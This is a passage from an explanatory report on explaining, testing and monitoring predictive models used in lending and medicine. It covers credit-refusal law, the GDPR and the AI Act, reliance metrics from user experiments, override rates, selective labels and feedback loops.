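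The old requirement also allowed misleading displays because vendors could provide the information through a link. A doctor might see only a score of 32% and never open the page explaining that the developers had tested the model only on adults. Even if she did, the page would describe the model in general, not how reliable it was for her patient. The information is more useful to the people who choose the model, who could use it to limit where the score appears. For example, they could have the hospital's software hide the score for children, so that doctors wouldn't mistakenly use it for a child even if they never opened the link.

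### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants the right to reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons specifically. A lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

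The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for refusing credit. Lenders often take their reasons from a checklist on the official sample form. Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking a box is enough only if it gives a specific and principal reason for that particular refusal.

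The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on firms. It claimed that its guidance had departed from the statutes in many instances, but did not name either circular as an example.

Lenders must still give specific reasons, because an agency cannot repeal a statute or regulation by withdrawing its commentary. The risk of enforcement has changed, because the Bureau said in the notice that it is cutting its own enforcement back to what statutes require. But other federal regulators and state attorneys general keep their powers, and applicants can sue under the Act. A lender that gave vaguer reasons because of the withdrawal would therefore be taking a legal risk.

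Suppose a model counts an applicant's occupation against her, and the lender ticks "income insufficient" on her notice because that is the closest box. The notice would break the law, because the stated reason is not the real one. A notice can also mislead when every reason on it is accurate. The main reason can depend on which applicants the lender compares her with, so two lenders could use the same model on the same file and lawfully give her different main reasons.

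### What the GDPR already requires in Europe

The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Firms may make them only in certain circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract. The person can usually ask for a human to intervene, and can request meaningful information about the logic of the decision. Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union have made these rights more useful to borrowers.

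In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score was made.

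After the ruling, it is harder to avoid the GDPR by adding a person who approves whatever the software outputs. If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, having a loan officer click the final button probably does not change the score's legal status. That status might change if officers regularly investigate cases and depart from the score, so a lender should record how often they do this.

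In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court settled what kind of explanation a person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

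Companies often refuse to explain scores because their methods are trade secrets. The Court held that this does not automatically excuse them. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the trade secret against the person's right to an explanation and decides how much the person can see.

This kind of explanation could still leave her worse informed than she thinks. For example, the company might truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she had moved house less often. But if the agency had mixed up her addresses with someone else's, she would need to see the recorded addresses to find the mistake. She can ask for them because the GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their data, but a company that wants to help her should send the addresses with the explanation.

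### What the AI Act will add

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness and many medical devices that use AI. For these systems, the Act's duties concern three parts of the arrangement:

- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output. The provider must supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks.
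- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers of credit-scoring systems must also tell applicants that they are using one.

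These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU's stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission can also limit several of the duties for medical devices, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where existing product law protects people equally well.

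A training duty already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure sufficient "AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could comply by running a course, although training did not protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial from wrong advice.

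Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but a provider might try to satisfy it with a warning that the system can be wrong. A brief warning was not enough to prevent missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. A provider that takes the Article seriously should test whether people override the system when it is wrong.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right covers decisions in which a person takes part, whereas the GDPR's rule is about solely automated ones. The right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so it would help a refused borrower and perhaps someone whom emergency triage software ranked too low, but not most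 patients whose scans an AI misread.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The July regulation did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act will cover a high-risk system already in service by then only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a lender start using a model in November 2027, never significantly change its design, and refuse to give explanations under Article 86. It is also unclear whether retraining the same model on new data counts as a change in design. Until a court decides, European borrowers have firmer rights under the GDPR.

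Once Article 86 takes effect, a lender could answer a borrower's request for an explanation with "our software produced a risk score, and an officer considered it with your income and debts". This describes the system's role and names the main elements of the decision, but it would mislead the borrower if the officer had followed the score in every case that month. An honest answer would also state how much the score influenced the decision.

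### What regulators can see

Regulators can look for patterns across thousands of refusals that a single borrower cannot see. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and to design the systems to log their own operation. The July regulation also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the system. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, so an investigator can compare the stated reasons for a refusal with the data behind them.

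Documentation that complies with the law can also be misleading. A lender could submit a calibration plot that looks perfect only because errors in different groups of borrowers cancel out. A regulator should therefore ask for results by group, but lenders often lack the data on sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity, needed to produce them. The July regulation now allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards.

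### Whether the law should require explanations

The case for a legal duty is strongest for people who cannot choose the system used to judge them. A hospital can refuse to buy an undocumented model, but a borrower cannot choose her lender's model, and the lender gains little by helping someone it has refused. According to a summary by NASCUS, an association of American state credit-union supervisors, the CFPB defended refusal notices because they let applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. People can use such information if the error is visible. Nearly all participants in Belton and colleagues' experiment did so when a refusal was based on a false record.

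The argument against a duty to explain is that it costs money and may not improve decisions. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC justified dropping model cards partly because they lacked demonstrated clinical utility. The experiments on explanations give the argument some support. They often found no benefit, and sometimes found that explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. Disclosing more can also backfire, as it did when Belton and colleagues showed participants the exact decision rule.

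ONC's argument is weaker for model cards than for explanations of single predictions. The requirement had applied to vendors for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, which left little time to gather evidence of its effects. Model cards can also prevent harm before a doctor sees a prediction, by stopping a hospital from using a model on the wrong patients, and a study of bedside decisions would not measure this benefit. The American Hospital Association, whose members buy these systems, asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports an official estimate that HTI-5 will save more than $1.5 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so the cost of model cards cannot be worked out from it.

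The evidence from both sides supports requiring facts that people can check more than it supports requiring an explanation of how the model produced its prediction. A borrower can compare a recorded debt with her bank statement, and a hospital can compare a vendor's claimed accuracy with its own patients' outcomes, but neither can easily check an explanation of why the model gave a particular score. A law that required disclosure of the inputs, their dates and sources, and the model's measured accuracy for each group would protect people better than one that any plausible explanation could satisfy.

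## Testing the display with its users

A hospital can test a new display by having doctors try it on past cases with known outcomes before they use it to treat patients. Suppose a dermatology clinic already shows its dermatologists a model's prediction of whether a mole is a melanoma, and is considering adding an explanation. It needs to know whether dermatologists make better decisions with the explanation, and what they do when the model is wrong.

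### Setting up the test

The clinic could proceed as follows.

1. Define the decision (here, whether to remove the mole) and the cost of each kind of error, and tell the participants both.
2. Write down the main outcome, the analysis and the smallest improvement worth having before collecting any data.
3. Recruit the people who will use the display, both junior and senior.
4. Choose past cases with confirmed diagnoses that the model did not see in training. Give participants what they would normally have, such as the patient's history and earlier photographs.
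5. Include enough cases on which the model is wrong.
6. Randomly assign participants to work without the model, with the prediction alone, or with the prediction and the explanation.
7. Compare the total cost of the decisions in the three groups, then compare the cases where the model was right and those where it was wrong separately.

Participants need to know how heavily each kind of error counts, because the clinic will use those weights to score them. If the clinic counts a missed melanoma as 20 times as harmful as removing a harmless mole but never tells them, a dermatologist who removes few moles may score badly only because she weighed the errors differently. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers cannot call such decisions worse or biased, because the scoring relies on information the participants never had.

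Fixing the main outcome in advance stops the clinic from picking whichever measure happened to improve. If the clinic checked ten unrelated measures of a display that changed nothing, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one looked statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) contains a hypothesis specific enough for this purpose, because the data could contradict any part of it. The hypothesis is that showing explanations when users' trust is low will reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance, and will therefore raise accuracy.

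The group that sees only the prediction is easy to leave out, but without it the clinic might credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the prediction. The clinic should also use the predictions it already has to work out how well the model would have done alone.

An accurate model makes few mistakes, so a test can easily contain too few of them. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and the dermatologists alone would have been right on half of the cases it gets wrong. Only 2.5% of their judgments would show whether they keep a right answer when the model contradicts it, so the clinic would need 1,600 judgments to collect 40 of this kind. It can reduce this number by including extra cases that the model gets wrong, provided it accounts for them when interpreting the results.

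### Why satisfaction, trust and agreement can mislead

A questionnaire is much cheaper than this kind of test, but Cau and Spano's lending experiment showed that the display people find clearest may not be the one that helps them most. Adding questions may not help, because the answers tend to reflect one overall impression. When people judged financial advice in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), their trust in it correlated most strongly with their rating of its overall quality, and their comfort with following it correlated most strongly with their trust. A display that makes a good impression would probably do well on all three ratings even if its advice were poor.

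Self-reported reliance is also only a rough measure of actual reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's recommendations. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, so a display that led more users to check the evidence could score lower on the questionnaire.

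How often users agree with the model is a measure of behaviour, but it rises whenever they follow more predictions, right or wrong. The accuracy of their final decisions is a better measure, though opposite behaviours can produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, with a model that is right in 70 cases out of 100.

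| Display | Predictions followed | Right predictions followed (of 70) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 30) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Explanation 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Explanation 2 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Both explanations raise accuracy by ten points, but people who see the first catch all of the model's mistakes and reject 40 of its correct answers, while people who see the second catch none of its mistakes. A clinic that measured only accuracy would think the two were equally good, and would not notice that the second had stopped its dermatologists from catching the model's mistakes.

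*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder, real case in which explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

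### Counting the errors a display corrects and causes

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures how a display changes people's minds by calculating two rates from the judge-advisor sequence of first answer, advice and final answer.

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first judgments that people correct after right advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first judgments corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first judgments followed by right advice}}.$$

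*Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first judgments that people keep after wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first judgments kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first judgments followed by wrong advice}}.$$

Both rates exclude cases where the person's first judgment agrees with the prediction, because someone who keeps her answer in those cases may be relying on the model, on herself or on both.

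Suppose the clinic tests two displays. With each, it collects 100 cases in which the dermatologist was wrong at first and the model was right, and 40 in which she was right and the model was wrong.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first judgments corrected, of 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Right first judgments kept, of 40 | 30 | 16 |
| Relative AI reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 40% |
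| New errors caused | 10 | 24 |
| Net gain if all errors count equally | 30 | 46 |
| Net gain if each new error counts three times | 10 | −2 |

If all errors are equally harmful, display B is better, because it adds 46 correct decisions and display A adds 30. If each new error a display causes does three times as much harm as a corrected error would have done, display A is better and display B is slightly worse than no model. The displays are equally good when a new error does about 2.1 times as much harm.

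Averaging the two rates would give the wrong answer, because it treats them as equally important although there were 100 chances to correct an error and only 40 to cause one. Display A averages 57.5% and display B 55%, so A would seem better even when all errors count equally.

The clinic should also compare both displays with following the model every time. That would correct all 100 wrong judgments but turn all 40 right ones into errors, for a net gain of 60, more than either display achieves. If a new error counts three times as much as a correction, the result would be a net loss of 20. Display B is the best of the three options only if a new error counts between about 1.9 and 2.1 times as much. Below that range, following the model every time is best, and above it, display A is best.

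Real displays can involve the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they showed only feature attributions (interval for the increase 0.3% to 32.9%), but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation (interval for the decrease 1.0% to 24.6%). These intervals are too wide to show whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

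Schemmer and colleagues tested feature attributions with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the explanations and 29.6% without them, while relative self-reliance was 69.5% with them and 71.9% without. Trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the change in behaviour. The researchers conclude that people were not simply following the AI more, because self-reliance did not fall significantly. This evidence is limited because each self-reliance figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a moderate fall could have gone undetected.

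### How dermatologists used right and wrong advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, applied these measures to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists gave a rating from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating and could then change their own. The researchers made the AI's rating wrong for five of the images and told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate.

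When the dermatologists' first judgment was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they corrected themselves in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10.0%. When their first judgment was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their judgment in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

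These figures probably overstate how stubborn the dermatologists were. The researchers counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 60 on a malignant lesion after correct advice was not counted as having corrected the mistake. They also chose the AI's mistakes at random, regardless of how hard each image was. A real model would probably do worse on the hard images, where dermatologists most need its help, so copying it might help them less. Even so, the ratings moved on average only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's, which is very little for a tool participants believed was right four times out of five.

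Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI were better at using its correct advice (higher relative AI reliance) but worse at resisting its wrong advice (lower relative self-reliance). Küper and colleagues state that trust explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance, but their test statistics imply only about 6%.

The study also shows that measured reliance depends heavily on whether researchers record the user's first judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten judged reliance from the final decision alone, ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that names all eight combinations of first judgment, advice and final decision. The first two methods give very different results on the dermatologists' data.

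| Method | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions only | 56% | 30% |
| First judgments taken into account | 14% | 90% |

These dermatologists' final decisions were wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong, but in 543 of those 625 they had already been wrong before they saw its rating. Judging by final decisions alone would therefore exaggerate how much they over-relied on the AI. A warning to be more careful with the AI would have addressed a smaller problem than the dermatologists' own initial errors. For the same reason, readers should check how each study defined over-reliance before comparing rates between studies.

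### Separating two sources of loss

A display can lead people to follow the model too often or too rarely, or to follow it at about the right rate but on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the losses from these errors separately by comparing users with an ideal chooser. Whenever a user's first judgment differs from the model's prediction, the ideal chooser picks whichever is more likely to be right.

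Across the clinic's 140 cases, an ideal chooser, who always knew whether the model's answer or her own was right, would follow the model 100 times and make 140 correct decisions. Dermatologists using display A followed it 50 times, correcting 40 errors and introducing 10 new ones. An ideal chooser limited to following the model 50 times would do so only where it was right. She would gain 50 correct decisions and keep all 40 of her own, for a total of 90.

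| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions followed, of 140 | 50 | 94 |
| Correct decisions by an ideal chooser limited to that number | 90 | 134 |
| Correct decisions by the dermatologists | 70 | 86 |
| Loss from following the model too much or too little | 50 | 6 |
| Loss from failing to tell good advice from bad | 20 | 48 |

Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*. Dermatologists using display A mainly need to follow the model more often, so evidence of its accuracy might help them. Those using display B follow it almost as often as they should but choose the wrong cases, so they need information that helps them recognize its mistakes, such as how it did on similar patients. They already follow the model slightly less often than the ideal chooser would, so the 24 wrong predictions they accepted are not a reason to tell them to trust it less.

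Nobody could reach 140, because some of the model's mistakes look exactly like its successes. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more cautious benchmark. They group similar cases, check whether the person or the AI does better in each group, and have the ideal chooser always pick the better one for that group. The framework also lets the clinic give a missed melanoma more weight than other errors. It is less suitable when a user can choose an answer between the two, such as a probability between two estimates.

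Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from an American law-school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but this did little harm to their results. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

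In another study, by Lai and Tan, people looked for fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal chooser would have gained very little from adding their judgments to the AI's, so no display could have made the combination much better than the AI alone. A clinic can check for this before it designs a display, using only the dermatologists' unaided judgments, the model's predictions and the true diagnoses. If the ideal chooser barely beats the model, the clinic should consider delegating those cases to the model or giving dermatologists information that the model lacks.

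In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Reliance loss was lower when people made a judgment before seeing the AI's prediction, but discrimination loss was slightly higher. Judging first seems to have helped them follow the AI at a better overall rate without helping them notice which of its predictions were wrong.

### What can make a test misleading

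Asking users for a first judgment before they see the prediction can change the behaviour the clinic wants to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stay close to their first answer, and that many real decisions do not include this step. If the clinic's software normally shows the prediction immediately, the main comparison should do the same. The clinic can collect first judgments in a separate session to find out why a display succeeded or failed.

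Adding model mistakes to a test makes it cheaper to run but can change which display scores better. Suppose mistakes were twice as common in the clinic's test as in ordinary work. In ordinary work, there would then be 20 chances to cause a new error for every 100 chances to correct one, compared with 40 in the test. Display A would correct 40 errors and cause 5, and display B would correct 70 and cause 12. Even if each new error counted three times, B would now be ahead, by 34 to 25.

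This adjustment assumes that people respond to a prediction in the same way however often the model is wrong. They may not, and a test can include far more mistakes than the model normally makes. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but they picked cases so that it was right only half the time. Von Felten and colleagues did the same with disease models that were 82% and 73% accurate. A clinic can check the assumption by showing some participants mistakes at the model's normal rate.

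A test that leaves out context can make professionals look less useful than they are. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study saw only an image, but in a clinic they could have asked whether the lesion had changed. When a lender tests a display on old files, its loan officers cannot call the applicants either. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to measure how much information people's decisions contain that the model's do not. A clinic could calculate this with and without the patients' histories. If the histories make a large difference, the clinic should not use a test on images alone to decide how much to delegate to the model.

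Small samples are hard to avoid when the participants are specialists. Küper and colleagues emailed every member of the German dermatologists' professional association and received 256 responses in three months. If a test includes 40 cases in which a dermatologist could keep a right answer, a relative self-reliance of 75% has a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. The clinic would need about 325 such cases for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65%. It would need more if each dermatologist supplied several, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. A clinic with 12 dermatologists could run the test jointly with other clinics or accept that it can detect only large differences.

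Members of the public are much easier to recruit than professionals but can be poor substitutes for them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on novices. Küper and colleagues compared their dermatologists with members of the public who had classified paintings by period in an earlier experiment. The dermatologists were less willing to take correct advice but better at resisting wrong advice. The tasks differed, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. Still, a clinic that tested its display on the public might choose one that discourages over-reliance, when its dermatologists' main problem is ignoring good advice.

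*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that its findings from online participants probably extend to professionals, because the findings depend on how expert people believe they are. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but someone who feels confident about money has not necessarily spent years seeing how loans turn out. For an app meant for patients or borrowers, members of the public are the right participants, preferably ones who face the decision themselves.

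People's judgments can also change as they work through the cases. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, participants' first judgments gradually shifted towards the diagnosis the skewed model gave most often. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot detect this, because both assume that the model has not influenced the first judgment. The clinic should therefore compare first judgments with those of the group that never saw the model, both early and late in the session. It should also randomise the order of cases for each participant, and reveal the right answers only if users would learn them as quickly in real work. Raees and Papangelis note that most research measures reliance in one-off interactions. A dermatologist who checks every prediction carefully during a two-hour test may stop doing so after three months of seeing the model make few errors.

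## Monitoring use and widening delegation

A display that passes its test can still fail in daily work because patients, borrowers and users change. An institution should therefore log every decision from the first day. The table shows a log entry for one loan.

| What to record | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction as displayed | "Default risk 21%: refuse", with the model version and inputs | What the officer actually saw |
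| First judgment | Unsure | How well she decides without the model |
| Final judgment | Approve | Whether the prediction changed her mind |
| Reason for the override | Lawsuit withdrawn, confirmed by phone | Information that the model lacks |
| Time spent | 6 minutes | Whether she could have read the file |
| Outcome | Repaid after 24 months | Who was right |

The software should save the prediction when it appears. If an auditor recalculates it a year later, a corrected credit file or a new version of the model may give a different number.

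### Reading an override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that users reject. A low rate can mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, of which 950 are right, and each overrides 40.

| | Careful doctor | Inattentive doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions rejected, of 950 | 10 | 38 |
| Wrong predictions rejected, of 50 | 30 | 2 |
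| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Correct decisions | 970 | 914 |

The inattentive doctor overrides at random and makes fewer correct decisions than the 950 she would have made by accepting every prediction. Only the outcomes can distinguish the two doctors with certainty, but there are earlier clues in the log. The careful doctor's overrides should cluster where the model was unsure or an input was wrong, and her reasons should include facts that someone can check. Time spent on a case is a weaker clue, because an experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds for an easy scan.

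A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since users may be rejecting good advice or the model may perform poorly at this hospital. Managers should not set a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by rejecting predictions at random.

### Outcomes that never appear

When a lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether she would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses LendingClub's records for 2012, which contain 53,367 loans and 337,277 refusals, so the lender could check its predictions on only about one application in seven.

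Those loans also looked the safest, so a new model tested only on them will seem more accurate than it would be on all applicants, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Overrides make the problem worse. If an officer refuses someone because of a court judgment that the model does not use, the model's inputs no longer explain why the outcome is missing. This is another reason to record the officer's reason for an override.

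Lenders often use accepted loans to estimate whether refused applicants would have defaulted, but Kozodoi and colleagues found that this did little to improve scoring models. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank and concludes that the data cannot determine the correction needed for the refused applicants. The bank had accepted 4,000 of the applications, and 169 of those loans defaulted.

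A lender can at least calculate a range for the default rate of the applicants it refused. Mansouri's method starts with an assumption about how much they could differ from accepted applicants. Suppose 10% of accepted applicants with a certain profile default, and the lender assumes that the odds of default for refused applicants with the same profile are between half and twice those of the accepted ones. The default rate of the refused applicants then lies between 5.3% and 18.2%. This range includes the 16.7% cut-off from the earlier example, so the lender cannot tell whether it was right to refuse them, and more data on accepted loans would not help.

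The direct remedy is to approve some applicants whom the model would refuse. According to *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a Nigerian digital lender did this with 4% of its new applicants and limited their first loans to between about $3 and $36. In *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023), a lending platform approved every applicant for a period.

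With the costs used earlier, approving someone with a 20% default risk loses the lender $200 on average, and approving someone with a 50% risk loses $2,000. If the lender approves some applicants it would normally reject to learn whether they repay, it therefore loses least on those whose risk is just above the cut-off. Their outcomes also show whether the cut-off is in the right place. A default harms the borrower too, so the loans should be small.

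Choosing which outcomes to look up can also save money when they are already recorded elsewhere, such as by another lender. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then revealed some of them. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen where they mattered most, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%.

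Hospitals have a similar problem, because they can confirm a diagnosis only in patients they test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long known this as verification bias. If doctors mainly test the patients whom a model flags, the cases it misses may never enter the records, and the model will seem to miss almost none.

### When treatment changes the outcome

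Acting on a prediction can also stop it from coming true. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the deteriorations. In the records, only ten of the 100 alerts then look correct, although 40 were. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows in simulations that a model appears less accurate the more harm it prevents. A hospital that judged the model by its apparent accuracy might switch off a useful alert.

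To correct the figure, the hospital has to add back the cases that the alerts prevented:

$$\text{share of alerts that were right} = \frac{\text{bad outcomes after alerts} + \text{bad outcomes prevented}}{\text{alerts}}.$$

Here that is (10 + 30)/100, or 40%. The number prevented is difficult to determine because the hospital has to estimate it from the effect of the treatment and how many more patients receive it because of the model. A hidden difference between treated and untreated patients would make the estimate wrong. The hospital could instead withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this may put those patients at risk once staff depend on the tool.

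The reverse can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy, so it uses a model to reserve the treatment for patients likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner. The model then separates long and short survivors better than before because withholding treatment has shortened these patients' lives.

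Measured accuracy can therefore fall after release because a model helps people, or rise because it hurts them. A hospital has to monitor who gets treated and how they fare, as well as whether predictions come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes models that estimate a patient's outcome under a particular treatment. With such a model, the display in the radiotherapy example could show estimated survival with and without treatment, which the doctor needs to compare.

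### Why users may not notice that the model is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a bad model from their own patients' results. Each of 223 physicians, recruited online, saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

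In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each group.

| | Patients treated | Physicians' average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
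| Useful drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Useful drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians who followed the labels produced results that seemed to support them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the others, because more of them received the drug. To avoid being misled, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups. In the second experiment, both groups recovered equally often, so a difference in recovery could not explain why the ratings still differed by 20 points.

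The experiments had no group without labels, so they cannot show how much the AI contributed to the belief that a useless drug worked. People tend to overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The difference in results between the two labels is better evidence of the AI's influence. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that physicians who knew nothing about the disease had some reason to defer to the AI, especially as nobody had told them whether it had been validated. Real doctors would know more about their patients, but they would wait longer for outcomes and see them less reliably.

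People did learn to correct a misleading AI in Li and Steyvers' dot experiment, where they found out after every trial whether the AI had been right. The error in the labels was visible only in rates across many patients, because any one patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it.

Those monitoring the model therefore have to make this comparison for users. A hospital can pool the cases of all its doctors, compare treated with untreated patients under each label, adjust for how ill they were, and wait for outcomes that arrive after the doctor has moved on. The hospital also has to give someone the authority to withdraw a label. It cannot wait for doctors to complain, because the log entries of doctors in the experiment would mostly have matched a worthless classification.

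### A sepsis alert after release

Epic, an American maker of health-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Several outside evaluations found that it performed poorly. One possible reason is that it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the alert may add nothing to what she knows. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, in two county emergency departments, the alert missed too many cases to be useful and its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert) was similar to that of random alerts.

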